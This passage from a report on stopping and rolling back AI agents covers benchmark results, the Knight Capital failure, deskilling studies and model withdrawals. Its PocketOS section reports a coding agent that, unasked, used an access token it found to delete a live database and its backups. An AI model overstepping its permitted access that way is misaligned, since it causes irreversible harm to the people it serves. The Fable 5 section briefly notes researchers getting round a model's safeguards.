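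The team compared RAC with ordinary agents and with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans in advance both the steps and how to undo them. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, RAC succeeded 97 percent of the time and an ordinary agent 82 percent. On telecoms tasks, the rates were 99 and 45 percent. The test also counts an agent as successful if it declines a task and leaves no side effects, so SagaLLM scored 100 percent in telecoms while completing only 2 percent of the tasks.

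In a harder test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one after another. The team made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the team repeated them with the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. Still, the results are not encouraging, because the agent had only two bookings to undo and the way to undo each was obvious.

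RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating step for it, a weakness that would matter to the insurer. If nobody has paired the email tool with a step that sends a correction, and RAC doesn't find one itself, the software could report a complete rollback without correcting a mistaken email to a customer. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification and may need more work.

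### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database to a coding agent in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud host, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, so an off switch would have been of little use. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

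*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deleting a database as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same instruction directly to Railway's servers, they deleted the database immediately, with no undo. The request also made the backups appear to be gone.

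Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

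PocketOS could not restore the database by itself and depended on its host to recover it. An administrator who revoked only the credentials that the company had deliberately given the agent would have missed the token it found on the computer. In a smaller incident, an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

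### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A rollback can also make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Knight's failure involved conventional trading software, not AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described it in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

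Knight used an automated router called SMARS, which took customers' orders and sent them to the market as one or more smaller orders. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated.

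In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme opening on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. It began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

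Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

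Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not set up anything to stop trading when the limit was exceeded. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no instructions for handling a serious incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

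In one attempt to fix the fault, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, so the rollback spread the fault from the eighth server to the other seven.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later. Stopping the router did not remove these positions, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. Other investors had meanwhile traded at distorted prices, which moved by more than 10 percent in 37 of the stocks.

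The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They had none, though such guidance helps only if people are willing to act on it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

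The same kind of rollback error could happen with an agent. Suppose the legal department has adapted its script to the rescaled fraud scores by lowering the threshold from 80 to 60. If the insurer restores the old version of the agent, the scores return to the old scale, and the script sends the investigator many claims that nobody considers suspicious. The old version worked when the insurer last used it, but the systems around it have changed. An agent may also be harder to check after a rollback than Knight's router was, because it can respond differently to the same claim on different days.

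The insurer's one advantage over Knight is that its agent works more slowly. At 2,000 claims a day, it would handle about 62 in 45 minutes, so the directors could spend some of that time finding out what has changed since the old version last ran.

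## Losing the ability to work without the agent

Each day without its agent adds 1,600 claims to the insurer's backlog, because only 12 handlers remain. The insurer could cope with that for a day or two, but if the agent had to stay off, the insurer would need a staff of 60 again. If it could hire four handlers a week, each working at full speed from the first day, it would reach 60 after twelve weeks, with 52,000 claims waiting. The staff could then keep up with new claims but not shorten the queue, and a customer would wait more than five weeks for an answer.

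At first, the insurer had everything it needed to handle claims without the agent, but it lost that ability through a series of sensible cost savings. It didn't replace claims handlers who left. Those who stayed now spend their days checking the agent's decisions and have become slower at making their own. The claims manual still describes a screen that the company replaced last year, and nobody has corrected it because nobody reads it. The company has also cancelled its licence for the old claims software, since the agent writes directly to the database.

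These losses compound because a new handler would have learned the job from the manual, the software and an experienced colleague. They are also poorly recorded. The payroll shows that 48 people have left, but nobody has documented how slow the other 12 have become, and the emergency plan may still call for 60 handlers to take over.

### Bainbridge on operators who only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of fading skill. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which a person monitors automatic controls and takes over when they fail. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers who distrust human operators still leave them the tasks the engineers can't work out how to automate. Taking over in an emergency is one of these tasks, and watching a machine gives an operator no practice at it.

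An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. She added that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do.

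Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Operators may also want the practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual control.

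Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of operators and did not measure how quickly their skills fade. The operators she described were also still in the control room, while most of the insurer's handlers have left the company.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who examine the bowel with a camera lost skill after using AI. Four Polish medical centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its use became routine. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

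The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and in 22.4 percent after it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or large. In a model that also accounted for patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was associated with 31 percent lower odds of finding an adenoma.

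Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and that the extra workload might have caused the fall. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two poor performers are therefore unlikely to have caused it, but a heavier workload could have affected most of the group. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk suspected overreliance on AI. A trial that assigned some endoscopists to work with AI for months and others to work without it would give a clearer answer.

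The study measured how well individual doctors performed without the tool after becoming used to it, but did not test whether they would recover with practice. The centres had kept their endoscopists, so the study does not show what happens when an organisation lets its experts go. The AI only helped doctors look, and they still carried out every examination themselves. Claims handlers whose agent makes the whole decision get less practice than these doctors did and might lose more skill.

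### Trials of unaided work after AI help

Experiments can rule out differences in workload, but most run for minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which gave full answers on request, and the other practised without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

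| Trial | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement with the AI's help. In the second trial, they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

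How people used the AI may also matter. In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people got 65 percent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76 percent right, almost the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

These trials seem to measure missed practice and reduced effort rather than the loss of an established skill, because the control group had just practised alone, most of the AI group had not, and a quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar short-term gap with logic puzzles. After the AI was removed, people who had asked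 for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The gap may exist because slower solvers were more likely to ask for help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some people AI help with a programming library they had not used before. Those with access showed less mastery of the library, according to a summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). They had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, which is what Bainbridge feared would happen to later operators. The summary adds that such results do not establish lasting loss. It also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI help improved performance while it was available and detected no decline in skill afterwards.

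Experienced programmers may still be able to work without AI but refuse to do so. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 57 open-source developers, with a median of ten years' experience, $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others declined to join the study, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour. These developers could presumably still program without AI, but METR did not test whether they had got worse at it. A manager who switches off a coding agent still needs people who are willing to do its work, and some of the best might leave instead.

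### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

When people suddenly lose access to AI, researchers can study them at their ordinary work. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there until 28 April. Economists used the public records of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italians with programmers in countries that kept access:

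effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second difference removes whatever affected every country, such as the approach of Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then returned to normal over the next three. However, only about 2 percent of users made a release on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

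Italians also quickly looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had released less because they were busy regaining access to ChatGPT.

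Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban and found no significant fall in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. The earlier finding that output halved is therefore unreliable. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, so few had to work without any AI.

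Four days may be too short to show the harm, since programmers design, write and test code over weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Italian output fell by 6.4 percent over the four weeks of the ban, but did not differ significantly from its earlier level once access returned.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. This doesn't contradict Shen and Tamkin, because a programmer can use a language in a project without understanding it well.

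Italy's ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence about today's agents. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and almost every programmer had learned to work without it. They used it mostly for advice and pieces of code, not to run whole tasks. The studies therefore measure how much a new tool was helping people who still had their old skills.

### Outages of chatbots and coding agents

Outages are shorter than the Italian ban but increasingly common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which user reports of trouble with a service were more than ten times their usual level. It found six such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

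Some of the best measurements come from finance, because stock exchanges record every trade. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6 percent. Singapore Management University reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found a drop of roughly 6 percent in total volume on the New York Stock Exchange during eight outages in 2023.

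These studies measure activity while the tool is unavailable, so they can't show whether investors had become worse at choosing shares. Less trading also isn't necessarily harmful. Share prices were about 9 percent less volatile during the outages in He's study, apparently because fewer people were acting on the same advice.

For coding agents, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. After Claude went down on 24 February 2026, a start-up founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90 percent. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* repeats the figure without any measurement to support it. Rowe (2026) gives a calmer account of intermittent Claude outages that March. Rowe switched to Google's Gemini and got the work done, but could not plan without knowing whether to wait or to explain everything again to another model.

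Rowe also mentions setting work aside after reaching Claude's usage limit, reasoning that it makes more sense to wait two hours for the AI than to spend an hour doing the task by hand. Frequent outages may therefore do little to keep people in practice, because those who expect the service back soon will wait and others will use a different AI.

### Skill and organisational capacity

An organisation can lose its fallback even if none of its workers gets worse at the job. Suppose the insurer's 12 remaining handlers now work at three-quarters of their old speed. They would process 300 claims a day instead of 400, and retraining them would recover the missing 100. The other 1,600 claims in the daily shortfall would remain, because the handlers who used to process them have gone. The trials and the endoscopy study concern declines in workers' performance, like the handlers' slowdown. A fallback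 ratio, the share of normal work an organisation can do without its agent, would reflect both losses.

New staff would not fill the gap at once, because somebody has to train them. If the 12 handlers worked at their old speed but spent half of each day teaching, they would process only 200 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,800 a day. Going back to manual work, as Pentagon staff did for some tasks after losing Claude, also requires accounts, software and authority that people may no longer have. The insurer's handlers might still be able to judge a claim but no longer have permission to release a payment.

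*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing how work itself changes. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long things would take. Many were reluctant to bother other people with questions, though some who did ask found the answers better than the AI's.

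Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that their skills had decayed. But one student said she could not do her coding assignments at all without ChatGPT, because she had never done one without it. The participants were also volunteers who knew they could use AI again within days, so they could postpone work until then, which an employee whose agent is off for good can't do.

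### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Keeping enough staff to take over all of an agent's work may cost more than it is worth. If a handler costs $60,000 a year, 48 spare handlers would cost the insurer $2.88 million a year. If it expected to need them once a decade, they would have to save it more than $28.8 million that one time to justify the expense.

People make the same calculation about their own skills. A computer science student in the diary study described herself as a researcher, not a developer, and saw no need to put effort into learning to code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but notes that this argument fails where the AI is weak or absent. Liu and colleagues also object that a skill that looks dispensable may be needed to learn skills that people can't do without. People may be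 able to leave fractions to a calculator, but they need to understand fractions to learn algebra.

The insurer could handle the most urgent claims first. Its 12 handlers might be enough for customers whose homes are uninhabitable, while people with cracked windscreens wait or receive a standard payment. The insurer could then let its staff lose the skill of pricing windscreen claims.

It could not safely do the same with the ability to tell genuine claims from false ones. It needs that ability to notice if the agent is paying false claims while it runs, and to work out which payments to recover after a stop. Following Bainbridge's advice, each handler could decide five claims a day from scratch before seeing the agent's answer. This would take about 15 percent of their time and cover 60 claims, or 3 percent of the daily total. Each disagreement would also be a reason to check whether the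 handler or the agent was wrong.

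## What happened when AI models in use were withdrawn

In 2026 the US government twice forced users to give up AI models made by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Defense Department took more than seven months to remove Claude from its own systems. In June, during that removal, an export-control order covered two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours. In 2025, OpenAI had removed a popular model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT and brought it back within days because users objected.

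### Claude at the Pentagon before the ban

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (2026). CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* (2026) that no other company's models were running on those networks when the ban came. Claude mainly summarised intelligence reports and found patterns in them faster than a human analyst could. It also worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets.

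Much of this use was simpler than an agent's work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude was closer to a chatbot, sat on top of existing software and could not set off a weapon. But some staff had used it to build agents that searched large amounts of data, and many developers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

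The ban grew out of a contract dispute. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials expected that ending the relationship would take some effort. A senior administration official said in mid-February that if the department dropped Anthropic, there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)).

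### A deadline that moved by a month

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and gave his department six months to remove its products. At first he also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the government later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

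Several orders followed, with different deadlines. The dates come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date of order | Who gave it | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | The department's chief information officer | 29 September |
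| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

The April memo from Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, used almost the same words as her March memo, but it restarted the 180-day clock and no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. She may have written it because a federal judge in San Francisco had blocked one of the two legal designations behind the ban a week earlier, a ruling described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). The other designation stayed in force, and an appeals court upheld it on 25 September, four days before the deadline (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The lawsuits did not stop the removal, but until its last week nobody could be sure the ban would survive.

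Davies allowed exceptions, which only she could grant. A unit had to show that the work was critical to national security and that no viable alternative existed, and submit a plan for limiting the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that she also told officials to begin with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Starting with those systems makes sense if the supplier is a security threat, but they are also where a faulty replacement could do the most harm.

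The instructions took months to reach the people who had to carry them out. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors came on 9 July, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, and left them 54 days to remove everything. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, but those who first heard in July had less than a third of the time between the announcement and the deadline left.

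### Finding out where Claude was

The department ordered the removal before it knew everything that needed to be removed. It told contractors to assess how much they relied on Anthropic's products and report back. The research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find every use of those products in their systems.

Many vendors could not easily tell whether they used Anthropic's models, because they might have bought programs without knowing which model ran inside, like the insurer with its letter-writing software. Breaking Defense pointed out that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. They might, for example, be using open-source code that came from the company.

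Mayer Brown found that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, sent contractors different forms with different deadlines. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. Some forms covered only whether a company used Anthropic's products on a particular contract. Others covered every supplier further down the chain, any plans to adopt the products later, and how long removal would take. One was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Many of the longer questionnaires cited the federal law against making false statements to the government, so a careless answer could have legal consequences.

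Mayer Brown advised its clients not to certify more than they had verified. That is sensible for a company, but it limits what the department can learn. A contractor that checks one contract and reports no use of Claude there hasn't examined the rest of its business, and officials can't combine answers to different questions into one reliable register.

Smaller companies moved faster. Within days of the ban, ten companies in the portfolio of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were looking for a replacement, according to one of the firm's partners (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, 2026). They probably had fewer layers of suppliers to question, and their large defence contracts gave them a strong reason to act quickly, or at least to tell their investors that they were.

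### Rebuilt workflows, spreadsheets and deliberate delays

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Replacing what people had built around Claude was apparently harder. Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to a March Reuters report republished by Air Force Times. Developers who moved to another company's agents would lose the ones they had created to sift data.

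A Pentagon official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with programs like Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful but said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". This is the clearest sign of staff falling back on other ways to do the work, though nobody has published figures on how much longer it took them or how many questions they stopped asking.

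A Pentagon technologist said that some other staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. If so, those offices were becoming more dependent on Claude after the order to remove it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Offices had reason to wait for a settlement, because one that rebuilt its workflows in April would have wasted the effort if the ban had ended in May. Contractors also had to choose between switching fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Breaking Defense noted that a court defeat could force the government to undo much of the work. No settlement came, and the offices that had waited were left with less time to rebuild their workflows.

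The military could not simply stop either, because it was using Claude in the war with Iran. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Three days later Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026)). In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

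Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, the head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished in a little over seven months. Saunders may have been estimating the time to replace a whole system, whereas Maven kept its software and changed the model inside it. Officials can also speed up approvals when the defence secretary wants something done.

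### The last tenth

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in late August that the department had deleted more than 90 percent of Anthropic's software and would finish by the end of September (Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*, 2026). On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" had moved (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Progress may have slowed near the end, or he may have been giving a rough estimate both times. It is also unclear what he was counting. If he meant systems, and the remaining tenth did half of the work, the department had much more left to do than 90 percent suggests.

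Michael added that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said people had still been actively using Claude to analyse data the week before, according to a Russian-language summary, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

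These accounts conflict if the sources were describing Maven. If they were describing other systems, Claude may have been in use in the last tenth until the end. Or Maven may have officially moved while some of its users kept an older form of access to Claude. A department that relied on its contractors to report where Claude was in use might not have known about all such access.

How late the removal was depends on which deadline is used. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) measured from Hegseth's original date and found an unexplained delay of more than a month. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The announcement came less than a week after Davies's final deadline of 29 September.

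### Whether the removal went well

Michael thought so. He told reporters that the change had "been great", that military users of Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the outcome as a success. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither man offered measurements, and both could be right, because the rival models had improved in the meantime.

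Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably has little to do with the ban. The official complained of being unable to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, and access to Claude alone would not have fixed that.

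Learning to use a different model may take longer than installing it. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, until they adjusted. People who had built the most elaborate workflows would have the most to relearn.

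The October announcement therefore marks the end of Claude's removal, which may differ from the time to safe stop. Some offices may have been working well with another model by May. Others may still be slower than they were in February, even though Claude was removed from their computers long ago.

Michael conceded that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model. He said this was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the department would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its rivals. It now intends to use several. If a second model had already been certified and running on the classified networks, the department would have avoided much of the wait in 2026. The rebuilding would still have been necessary unless developers had also tested their prompts and workflows on that model, and staff would still have had to learn its weaknesses.

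Nobody has published the total cost. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Contractors had to search their systems and replace what they found. Mayer Brown advised them to document the extra labour and delay because they might be able to recover some of the expense from the government, and therefore from taxpayers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*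 (2026)).

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it complied. At 12:25 the next morning, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were off, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

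The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it had to cut off everyone to comply. The missing information was about who the users were, not what they needed, but it also made the stop more disruptive, because with a reliable record of nationality Anthropic could have kept serving many of its customers.

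Those customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which all kept running. They included Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable general model before Fable 5, and Fable 5 had been passing certain sensitive questions to Opus 4.8 since the launch. Most companies that had switched to Fable 5 on the Tuesday could return to the model they had used the day before, with prompts they had already tested and staff who remembered how to use it.

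The shutdown of Fable 5 caused plenty of alarm. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, quoted Nadia Kadhim, who runs the European research organisation Aithos, as warning that necessary services could stop at the whim of the American government. The British member of parliament Alistair Carns wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. His wording suggests that people had little need of Fable 5 after three days, since an organisation that is testing a model usually still has its old way of working. Willing's article is better evidence of a fear of dependence than of actual damage, because it gives no example of a service that failed and no figure for lost sales or output.

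Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Fable 5 behaved slightly differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocked a request, Fable 5 notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users complained within days that the model had got worse. A company whose coding agent ran on Fable 5 therefore had another change to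 test, because Opus 4.8 might now carry out some steps of a task.

Companies deciding whether to depend on Fable 5 had to consider its price as well as the chance of another shutdown. Anthropic had planned to include the model in subscriptions for only a few days after its return, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage, and then to charge for it separately. After complaints, it extended subscribers' full access to 12 July.

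### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, which it considered an improvement. No government had requested the removal, and users got no advance notice. Many objected immediately. Some had adapted their writing or other projects to GPT-4o's style, and others thought of it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days of withdrawing it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day.

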